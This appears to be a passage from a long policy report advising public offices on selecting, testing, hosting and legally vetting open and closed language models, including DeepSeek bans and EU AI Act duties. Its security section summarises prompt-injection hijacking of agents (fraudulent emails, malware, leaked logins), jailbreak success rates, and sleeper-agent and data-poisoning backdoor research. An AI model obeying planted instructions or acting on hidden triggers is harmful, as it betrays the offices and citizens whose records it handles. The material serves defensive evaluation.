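Medical studies show the same contrast between exams and working documents. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* found only a narrow gap between the open Llama 3.1 405B and the closed GPT-4o on previously unpublished Italian medical exams. GPT-4o scored over 96% on the tests for admission to specialist training. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested 17 open and commercial models on a task closer to office work, calculating a standard measure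 of patients' other illnesses from German diagnosis lists. The best model agreed with the experts in 78.5% of cases. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so unclear rules are unlikely to explain most of the errors.

Open models already help with some code that has to stay on an organisation's own machines. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), researchers had locally hosted models write the scripts that prepare data from long-running population studies. The models reproduced the human-written scripts reasonably well, but the researchers recommend human review of the code. They also expect better descriptions of the data to improve results more than a better model would.

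An office can't rely on automatic scores to test translation. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) warns that COMET, a widely used measure, can give high scores to an empty output or to untranslated text. Someone who reads both languages has to check a sample.

### What changes accuracy after the office has chosen a model

Quantisation usually lowers accuracy by a few points, but the loss depends on the method. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compressed the parameters of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to four bits and tested its reasoning in several languages. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points with one method and by 3.4 with another. The larger loss exceeds the gap between the two models in the worked example.

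The loss can also vary by language and type of question. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that compression lowered a small Qwen model's score by one point on questions written in Swahili, but by almost 12 on questions translated into Swahili. Larger models don't always lose less. In *OWL* (2025), a test of how well models recall world literature, storing parameters in eight bits lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by up to 25 points on newly translated passages, while the score of the much smaller 8B version changed little.

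Many compression methods use sample text to decide which parameters need the most precision. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no significant benefit on Norwegian questions from using Norwegian sample text instead of English. I see no reliable way to predict the loss from the language or the number of bits, so the office should test the exact file it intends to run. With V4.1-Flash, the problem arises mainly if somebody compresses DeepSeek's own release further.

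Hosting software can do much more damage than quantisation. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM's software. The test sent 4,000 requests, some of which required a tool call, a structured instruction to another program, for example to search a case register. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, but the model on vLLM produced only 218, mainly because the software left out the marker that tells the model to begin its answer. After repairs, the number rose to about 1,000, but nearly a quarter of the attempted calls were still invalid.

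The same model can also perform differently at different commercial hosts. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran three open models on its own servers, following their developers' instructions, and compared these reference results with those from companies that host the same models. On a test of tool calls, gpt-oss-120b scored 37% on the reference server but 22% at some hosts. On hard academic questions, GLM-5.2 scored half its reference result or less at some hosts, because they limited the length of its output and cut it off before it finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the reference results.

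Price lists don't show these differences. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of open models in late 2025 differed less in price than in speed, maximum text length and error handling. Moonshot has published a tool for checking hosts of its models. A full check takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. An office without such servers can send its own test cases to the host it plans to use. A contract should name the host, the exact model version, the precision of the parameters and the limits on input and output.

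Services that pass each request to whichever host is available add another kind of error. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. They set the models to choose the most likely answer every time, which should give the same label on each run. Through the routing service OpenRouter, only 26% to 92% of sentences, depending on the model, always got the same label. On the researchers' own hardware, all of them did. Choosing one fixed host wouldn't fully solve the problem, because for five of the eight models most of the variation occurred within single hosts. This gives a body that must treat identical claims identically a reason to run the model itself.

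Every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once, called its context length, and some hosts set a lower one. Software differs in how it handles longer texts. Dalerci and colleagues cut off the end, which in a case file could remove the most recent decision. But a long text can cause errors even when it fits. The small model Qwen3 4B came first on questions about short administrative passages and 20th on questions about legal texts averaging 5,500 words, although it can process far longer texts. Some of the reference answers for the legal texts may have been wrong, because the researchers collected them from websites without checking each one.

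Document retrieval can narrow the gap between open and closed models. Retrieval software searches a collection, such as the current benefit rules, and adds the relevant passages to the request. In *NitiBench+*, no open model scored above 3.92 without a search tool, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40. With the tool, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash gained at least 2.47 points to reach 6.39, while Fable 5.1 gained only 0.4. The gap between the best open and closed models shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.4. An office that compares models without the search system it plans to use may reject an open model that would have been good enough.

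Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of a particular kind of work, has more mixed effects. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), a specialised model averaged 0.68 across 12 tasks, compared with 0.61 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.57 for GPT-4o. It beat DeepSeek on seven tasks but did worse on the other five, scoring 0.11 against 0.34 on one. In the Italian medical exams, models specialised in medicine or Italian had no relevant advantage over general ones. Fine-tuning is most promising for a narrow task with many past examples, but the office has to repeat the training whenever it moves to a new model.

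### Signs that a test has gone wrong

If the test cases don't represent the real work, staff will correct more outputs than the test predicted. Translation is a common reason that test cases are unrepresentative. For *The detectability paradox*, nine medical experts rated 100 reports written by open-weight models. Reports based on machine-translated French texts scored 4.0 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.5 for the English reports. Reports based on texts originally written in French scored 4.9 for accuracy. The researchers attribute the lower fluency score to the translated texts, not the models' French. An office that tested a model with translated letters might have rejected it for faults caused by the translation.

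Regular checks on live work reveal this kind of problem. If a model that scored 91% in the test is equally accurate in use, it should usually get between 174 and 190 cases right in a random sample of 200 live cases. A lower number is a reason to look for types of case the test left out.

Using another language model to mark the answers is cheap, but it can distort the result because the judge may favour text in its own style. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers and others overrated them. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant favouritism among their three judges, but the judges often disagreed about which answers were good.

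A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased towards them or because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two explanations by comparing the judge's scores with reliable reference judgments. An office can do the same by having experts mark 100 of the cases. If the judge rates one model's answers higher than the experts do, but not the other's, the office shouldn't use the judge's scores to choose between the models.

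A model judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro's accuracy as a judge fell from 99.6% with the basic prompt to 82.3% with a long one. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that, on German medical texts, replacing experts with model judges reversed the winner in 41.7% of direct comparisons, and that the judges missed 10.2% of clinical errors. For benefit decisions or medical summaries, I would use a model judge only to pick out the answers an expert should check first.

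A test result may no longer apply after the model is updated. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that developers can change proprietary models without notice, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites evidence that OpenAI's models have changed within a single version. The first sign of such a change may be a sudden shift in the length of the answers or in how often staff correct them. Self-hosting a model keeps its parameters fixed, but new hosting software, a new prompt or an updated collection of rules can still change the answers.

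The office should therefore keep its test cases and repeat the paired comparison after each change, this time between the old set-up and the new one. Suppose the new version corrects 25 of the old version's errors but gets 20 cases wrong that the old version got right. Accuracy rises by only one point, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the 20 new errors may all concern the same type of claim, so somebody should read them before the update goes live.

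## Checking security risks and legal bans

A model can pass an office's accuracy test and still be illegal for that office to use. Every DeepSeek model is now illegal for most work in US federal civilian agencies. On 20 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bans these agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have. The order makes no exception for models run on an agency's own servers.

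### What the US order covers

According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the DHS order binds the civilian agencies of the executive branch but does not apply to their national security systems or to systems for compartmented intelligence. A December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The order does not cover state and city governments or private users, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

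Agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchases, approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove existing DeepSeek products immediately or request an exception. A request needs a "compelling justification", such as preventing damage to a mission-critical function, and should describe any other measures that would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides each request in writing. An agency could offer self-hosting as one of those measures, but would still need CISA's approval.

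The deadline for requests is uncertain. The order (Federal Register notice 2026-21447) gives its original release date as 24 July, and *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also places it in July, but *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. According to Bot Mutiny, agencies must apply within 60 days of the order's issuance, whereas Johnson writes that they must apply 60 days in advance. A 60-day period starting on 24 July ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice was published, while one starting at publication ends on 19 December. An agency that still depends on DeepSeek should ask CISA now which date applies.

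The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The published accounts do not include a definition of this phrase, which matters because other companies can build on open weights in several ways. The table gives a plain reading of the words, not an official interpretation.

| What the agency uses | Connection with DeepSeek | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
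| V4.1-Flash, downloaded and run on the agency's own server | DeepSeek made the model | Covered |
| A contractor's tool based on V4.1-Flash, with further training | The tool contains altered DeepSeek weights | Covered |
| A small Llama or Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs | DeepSeek made this version | Covered |
| Another company's model, trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs | The model contains no DeepSeek weights | Unclear |

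The last case is the hardest because distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without copying its parameters, so the new model's files may not mention DeepSeek. "Developed using" could include such a model, but a broad reading might also cover products whose suppliers don't know that some of their training data came from DeepSeek. Agencies can ask each supplier for a written statement that names the base model and any models whose outputs it used in training. They should also ask about other software, since programs such as DeepInfer are DeepSeek products too.

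Johnson notes that the order names no other Chinese model. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi would comply with the order. But if the agency used Kimi through Moonshot's own service, it would still face most of the risks that led DHS to act.

### Which risks self-hosting removes

DHS lists five main risks, and four of them depend on using DeepSeek's app or service.

| Risk stated by DHS | DeepSeek's app or service | Self-hosted model |
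|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities have wide legal powers over servers in China | Applies | Removed, because the documents stay elsewhere |
| Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal data and may let it track the user | Applies | Removed, because there is no account |
| Requests may carry sensitive government data to China | Applies | Removed if the server cannot connect to outside networks |
| DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical security flaws | Applies to the app | Removed, because nobody needs the app |
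| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Applies | Remains |

Several of these risks also exist outside China. Johnson observes that the concerns about personal data could apply equally to American services. A European ministry that sends case files to an American company has to ask the same questions about American law.

DHS has much less evidence for the fifth risk than for the fourth. It cites security research that found specific flaws in the app, but in the passages Bot Mutiny quotes, it says only that the models "may contain" malware or vulnerabilities.

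Malware in a download and bad behaviour in a model are different problems. Weights do nothing until a program reads them, but some older file formats can also hold code that runs when someone opens the file, and some models come with extra scripts. An office can avoid much of this danger by using a format that holds only data, such as safetensors, and by reading any scripts before running them. It can't learn how a model will behave by reading 552 billion parameters, so testers have to give the model tasks and watch what it does.

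### Following instructions planted in documents

An AI agent can read a letter and act on it, for example by sending an email or changing a record. But the letter may contain instructions meant for the agent instead of the caseworker. If the agent follows them, the sender has hijacked it. Self-hosting doesn't prevent this, because the instructions arrive in the office's ordinary post.

CAISI tested how often AI agents follow malicious instructions in September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It ran three DeepSeek models and American ones as agents in a simulated environment. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, followed malicious instructions 12 times as often on average as those based on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login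 details.

Open models have since improved. For its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, CAISI built a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. It planted instructions in each to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks. The testers started with 31 publicly known attacks, used one set of cases to find which worked best against each model, and measured the results on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

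CAISI then used an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, so its result matters more for an agency with valuable records. The result is also less certain, because CAISI used only one malicious task and one type of document.

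Closed models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Success rates varied greatly between models, and the more capable models were not always the safer ones, so a benchmark score doesn't show how well a model resists hijacking. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was rare.

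A low success rate gives limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In 2025, CAISI found that some models obeyed planted instructions 12 times as often as others. In a hypothetical case, that would mean one model obeying 6% of them and another 0.5%.

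| Attempts | Model that obeys 0.5% | Model that obeys 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | 52% |
| 50 | 22% | 95% |
| 200 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The more resistant model gives staff more time to notice the attempts, but it is still likely to fail eventually. An attacker who knows which open model an office uses can also practise on a private copy, where nobody will notice the failures. The office therefore has to limit the damage a hijacked agent could do. An agent that can only suggest a department for each letter can at worst misdirect some post. If the agent can also send email and open every case file, one planted sentence could be enough to make it leak those files.

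### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as asking for help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model complies anyway. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The later results for GLM-5.2 are mixed. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

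The closed models had an advantage in these tests because CAISI left on the extra filters that their developers run around them. It tested the open models without added filters, as an office would receive them. The results are therefore a fair guide to what a buyer gets, but they don't show whether the closed models would refuse as often without their filters. An office that hosts an open model itself can add its own filter.

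All these refusal rates are also a best case for open models, because anyone who has the weights can alter the model so that it stops refusing. CAISI points out that its tests measured only what people could achieve through the wording of their requests. The possibility of alteration is a serious concern for governments worried about public access to dangerous abilities. It matters little to whether a tax office should use the model, since criminals can download it whatever the office decides.

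How much refusals matter to an office depends on who can write to the model. If only trained staff use it to sort letters, a jailbreak is unlikely. A chatbot on a public website will receive all kinds of requests, and the office will be responsible for its replies. The office should test the complete service, including its filters, with harmful requests and with harmless ones that sound alarming. For example, a benefits chatbot that refuses to discuss domestic violence would fail people who urgently need help.

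### Repeating state narratives

Chinese models sometimes repeat their government's position on politically sensitive subjects. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

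CAISI got these answers from weights it ran itself. The tendency is therefore in the model, and running the model on a government server doesn't remove it.

Language made an even larger difference when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. These figures can't be compared with those for V3.1, because CAISI had since added questions and talking points. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 didn't cover the subject.

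All these questions were about sensitive subjects, so an office that checks parking appeals should see far lower rates. The risk is much greater for an asylum authority that uses a model to summarise Chinese-language reports about Xinjiang. A summary that left out evidence of persecution could contribute to a wrong decision, and a caseworker who doesn't read Chinese would be unlikely to notice the omission. The authority should include such reports in its test and have someone who reads Chinese check the summaries for omissions.

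CAISI looked for the narratives of only one government. Its results don't show whether American models favour American positions, which an office in a third country may also want to know. The US government chose the questions and decided which statements were misleading. Another government could write its own questions and give them to both kinds of model.

### Hidden triggers and insecure code

A model could behave well in every test and still contain a hidden trigger, a word or situation that makes it behave differently. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed this by training models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 but insert flaws when it was 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training. When the researchers trained the models to stop misbehaving in specially designed test cases, some became better at recognising the real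 trigger, which made the problem harder to find. An office can't assume that further training on its own documents would remove a trigger.

Someone other than the developer may have planted a hidden trigger in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 altered documents in the training data were enough to create a simple trigger. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones were trained on far more text. This trigger only made the models write nonsense, and it is uncertain whether the result holds for more harmful behaviour or for models the size of DeepSeek's. But any developer that trains on text from the internet, wherever it is based, could be exposed to this kind of attack.

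In both studies, the researchers planted the triggers themselves. I know of no public evidence that DeepSeek or any other major developer has deliberately put one in a released model. But testing can't prove that a model has none, because the testers would have to guess the trigger. The same uncertainty applies to closed models, whose weights customers can't examine. But customers of a closed model have a contract with a company they may be able to sue.

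A study by the security company CrowdStrike shows how a model can behave as if it had a trigger even if nobody planted one. In November 2025, the company reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained no sensitive terms, and in 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service can't explain the difference. The company found no proof of intent and suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions might have had this side effect.

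CrowdStrike tested a model from January 2025, and V4.1-Flash may behave differently. An office can easily check this by repeating some of its coding tasks with different place names or organisations and comparing the results. The 19% rate matters more to most offices because it applies to ordinary requests. Code from any model, open or closed, needs a security scan and a programmer's review before use.

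### Bans on the app and bans on the weights

Most early restrictions on DeepSeek covered its app and website. In March 2025, the US Commerce Department told its staff not to download, view or access apps or websites connected with DeepSeek, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*. Such rules often leave unclear whether an office may run the downloaded weights on its own server.

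Texas, New York and Virginia had already acted by then. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that New York banned the app from state-managed devices and networks on 10 February, and that Virginia followed a day later. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* prohibits state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's app, or any of the company's other applications, on government devices. It makes an exception for certified public safety purposes and also restricts state contractors. George Mason University's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025) shows how a public university applied the order to its own equipment and networks.

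The wording of Virginia's order may allow self-hosting, because a file of weights is not an application in the usual sense. But the order's purpose could support a broader interpretation, so a cautious official would get a written answer from the state before installing the model.

Other countries' rules differ in the same way. The table shows measures from 2025, some of which may have changed since.

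| Country | Measure | Does it cover self-hosted weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | No |
| Germany | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | No |
| South Korea | The privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended for about two months, and several ministries blocked access | No, for the regulator's measure |
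| Taiwan | The government barred public bodies from using DeepSeek | Unclear |
| Australia | The government banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from its systems and devices | Probably, because "products" is a broad word |
| Czechia | The government banned DeepSeek's products and services in public administration | The cybersecurity agency's warning exempts open models run locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers, if their code is open to review |

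The UK did not join the countries that announced government-wide bans in early 2025, so officials there would have to check their own department's security rules.

The Czech exemption comes closest to matching the rule to the risk. It bars uses that send documents to China but permits local use. However, local use doesn't prevent hijacking, biased summaries or insecure code. Under the American order, agencies don't have to judge each installation, but they also can't run a DeepSeek model on an isolated server to summarise documents that are already public.

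Federal agencies can also lose legal access to a closed American model because of a dispute between its developer and the government. The US government first used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law behind the DeepSeek order, in September 2025 against the software company Acronis (Mayer Brown, *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, 2025). In 2026, the Defense Department removed Anthropic from its supply chain, and an appeals court backed the decision on a broad reading of the same Act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The federal purchasing agency, GSA, took Anthropic off its main list of suppliers after the president told agencies to stop using the company's technology.

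### Reading the licence

Even if no ban applies, a public body needs the developer's permission to use the model. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets it use the model and share an altered version with other agencies, but the developer gives no warranty and accepts no liability.

The Apache 2.0 licence allows much the same as the MIT licence but also covers patents. Each contributor to the software gives users a licence to any of the contributor's patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues over patents in the software loses this patent licence. Anyone who passes on a changed version must mark the files they changed. For an office that only uses a model internally, the two licences differ little in practice.

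A lawyer should review custom licences. Some conditions affect only very large businesses, such as the revenue threshold that Moonshot set for companies hosting Kimi K3. A city that hosts the model for its own staff is unlikely to reach that threshold, but a company it hires to run the model might. Other conditions depend on location. For instance, Meta's Llama 4 licence does not give companies based in the European Union the right to use its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. A licence may also prohibit particular uses, which a police force or border agency should check especially carefully.

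A developer's licence doesn't protect the office from other people's legal claims. For example, if a model reproduces copyrighted text from its training data, the MIT licence doesn't give the office the right to publish it. Some developers of closed models promise to pay their business customers' costs in copyright disputes. A free download comes with no such promise, although a company that hosts the model may offer one for a fee.

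### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban models because they are Chinese or open. A public body's duties depend mainly on what it uses the model for and whether it is a deployer or a provider. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, while a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A council that buys a finished product for checking benefit claims is a deployer. If its own staff build the same product from V4.1-Flash, the council is a provider and has many more duties.

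The Act classes deciding who is entitled to essential public benefits as a high-risk use. A system that only sorts incoming letters by department will usually fall outside this class because it performs a narrow procedural task, provided it doesn't profile people. The Act exempts some free and open-source systems from its rules, but not high-risk ones.

For a high-risk system, a public body that is a deployer has to:

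- follow the provider's instructions and put trained people in charge of oversight
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use
- register its use of the system in an EU database
- tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them

A provider also has to manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation, show that the system is accurate and secure enough, and complete a formal assessment before putting it into service. For benefit decisions, the provider can do this assessment itself. A deployer can become a provider later, for example by substantially changing a high-risk system. It also becomes one if it starts using a general-purpose assistant to decide claims. Staff might do this without realising that it changes the council's legal position, so the council should approve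 new uses as carefully as new software.

The Act also has rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can apply to offices that fine-tune one. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies such a model takes on these duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For DeepSeek's V3, a third of the estimated $5.576 million training cost is about $1.86 million, and few offices would spend close to that to train a model on their own letters. They could still become providers of a high-risk system, since that depends on how the system is used.

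The ban on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, has applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties of model developers since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. A public body that publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must also label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

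The original Act also set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as benefit decisions until 2 December 2027 at the latest. An office should confirm the date in the current consolidated text. A server bought now for four years of use will still be running after either date, so the budget should include the cost of compliance.

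### A checklist before the model goes into use

An office can work through the following checks in order, since a ban or an unsuitable licence makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Find out where the model comes from. Record the developer, the full version label and any model that it was fine-tuned or distilled from. Compare these with the bans that bind the office and its contractors, and get a written ruling if the wording is unclear.

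2. Read the licence for that exact version. Keep a dated copy with the model, and check that it allows the planned use, the hosting company's role and any sharing with other agencies.

3. Check the files. Download them from the developer's official page in a format that holds only data, and compare each file's checksum with the published one. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A match shows that the copy is genuine, but not that the original is harmless. Have a programmer read any scripts that come with the model.

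4. Isolate the server. Block all outgoing connections except those that the work requires, then watch the network traffic during a trial. If the office's software tries to contact an unknown address, find out why before adding real documents.

5. Keep logs of requests, answers, actions and the version in use. Staff need them to trace a wrong decision or a hijacking attempt. The logs will contain personal data, so limit who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

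6. Limit what the model may do. Give it access only to the files needed for the current case, and let it write drafts instead of sending letters. Require a person to approve any payment, refusal or change to a record. Then plant harmless instructions in some test letters, such as a request to add a particular word to the summary, and see whether the model obeys. Repeat this test whenever the model, the prompt or the agent's permissions change.

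## Choosing where the model runs, and what governments have found

An office that has found an accurate, safe and lawful model still has to decide where to run it. The table compares five arrangements. Its last column uses the lag of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Arrangement | Who holds the documents | Who updates the model | What the office's staff must do | Accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
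| Closed model through its developer's service | The developer | The developer | Manage the contract and repeat the tests | None |
| Closed model in a government or national cloud | The cloud company, under the government's security rules | The developer and the cloud company | The same, and get the system approved | Depends on which models the cloud offers |
| Open model in a rented cloud | The hosting company | The host, unless the contract fixes the version | Test the host as well as the model | About three months, or more if the host sets the model up badly |
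| Open model on the office's own servers | The office | The office | Run, repair and secure the servers | About three months, or more if the best models don't fit the hardware |
| A mix, with software that picks a model for each request | Depends on the request | Each model's supplier | Everything the chosen models require, and maintain the sorting software | Depends on how well the software sorts |

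### What a national cloud protects

A national cloud can keep documents out of reach of foreign law and still leave the office dependent on one supplier. Stéphanie Schaer, head of the French state's digital directorate DINUM, described two separate aims to a parliamentary inquiry: foreign laws should not apply to sensitive data, and the state should be able to replace any part of its systems, for instance if a supplier goes bankrupt (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026).

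A closed French model on a French cloud meets the first aim but does less for the second, because the state can't keep running the model once its contract with the developer ends. A Chinese open model on the same cloud meets both aims for the copy already installed, although France would depend on a Chinese company for the next version. A supplier's nationality isn't always clear. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy pointed out that the main investors in Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, are not European.

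France certifies clouds for sensitive data under a scheme called SecNumCloud. Certification often adds 20% to 40% to the price, according to *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, a report by three French government inspectorates (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026). If the same surcharge applied to the median rents from August, eight chips would cost between $32 and $70 an hour instead of $27 to $50.

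A government cloud may also offer fewer models. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil launched in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT came later, in a version built for more than three million staff, according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* from the Air Force's Personnel Center. An office that needs the most accurate closed model should check that its cloud offers that exact version.

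Open models are easier to find on servers in a particular country. The French company Cloud Temple rents out access to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which it runs in France at about 104 tokens a second. In August 2026, Mistral began hosting other developers' open models, starting with Zhipu's GLM, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026). A European ministry can therefore use a Chinese model under a contract with a French company.

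### France moved from its own assistant to a commercial model

French officials first tried to build their own assistant, Albert. An engineer at DINUM wrote the first code in June 2023 and worked on it with eight colleagues, according to a prime minister's speech published by the Hôtel de Matignon. The government described Albert as sovereign, free and open, and in 2024 announced it would become the standard tool for all public staff.

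Cunéo and colleagues report that this never happened. Albert survives as a service for programmers, and the education authority Académie de Versailles lists it beside the assistant that civil servants now use. Albert may have run into problems that the inspectors found in French public AI generally. Ministries develop similar tools separately and pay for them from innovation budgets, which cover a prototype but not years of operation. By 2026, DINUM had counted 141 AI products in 80 government units.

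The French state then turned from an assistant it had developed itself to Mistral's proprietary models. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) sets out a test of these models on dedicated SecNumCloud servers run by Outscale, a French cloud company. It caps the finance ministry's share of the cost at €129,849 and requires an assistant based on Mistral Medium 3 or a later version.

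The trial ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with 10,000 licences. *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), by the state's public transformation directorate (DITP), reports how long volunteers took to complete two tasks with and without the assistant. Two markers then graded the results.

| Task | Time without | Time with | Mark out of 20 without | Mark out of 20 with |
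|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to a chain of emails | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summarising a six-page document | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

Only about 30 people took part, and DITP warns against generalising from the results. The experiment also doesn't show whether Albert, DeepSeek or ChatGPT would have helped more, because it compared using the assistant with using no assistant.

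The questionnaires come closer to that comparison, but they record opinions. Of the testers in the finance and justice ministries, 57% thought other AI tools met their needs better, yet 56% said they now used tools such as ChatGPT less often at work. So a less capable assistant can still reduce the number of documents staff paste into unapproved services. This matters because, in a survey cited by Cunéo and colleagues, 40% of French local government staff used AI tools without permission. The testers were not typical civil servants, though, since 86% of those who answered belonged to the highest grade and most had used AI before.

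On 16 June 2026, the government opened the assistant to about one million state employees, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026). *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the government also barred them from using services such as ChatGPT. DITP sent out its last questionnaire that month, so the answers can hardly have influenced the decision much.

### What the French service costs

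Cunéo and colleagues put the cost of the pilot at about €300,000 a year for eight chips and 10,000 active users, or €30 per active user. They assume that only a tenth of the people with access are active, so the contract would give nearly 100,000 people access. For one to two million staff, they estimate about €3 million a year before any new negotiation with the supplier.

That estimate depends heavily on how much people use the service. Half of the respondents in DITP's trial used the assistant at least once a week. They were probably keener than average, and the inspectors may define "active" differently. But if half of one million employees became active users at €30 each, the bill would be €15 million.

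Even then, the computing is cheap compared with staff time. If an hour of an employee's time costs €30, saving one hour a year covers the computing cost. The assistant saved 5.4 minutes per summary in DITP's test, so it would save an hour after 12 summaries. This calculation leaves out training, support and the time spent finding errors. One manager told DITP that the tool saved no time because everything still had to be checked.

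These prices look very different from the $511,000 annual budget for two owned servers, most of which was for staff. The French service rents chips and shares them among many ministries. A small agency renting eight chips for itself could not get the same cost per user.

### Platforms that the US and the UK closed

The US Air Force ran its own assistant, NIPRGPT, from June 2024. More than 700,000 people across the Defense Department used it. It closed on 31 December 2025, three weeks after the department introduced GenAI.mil for all its staff, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*.

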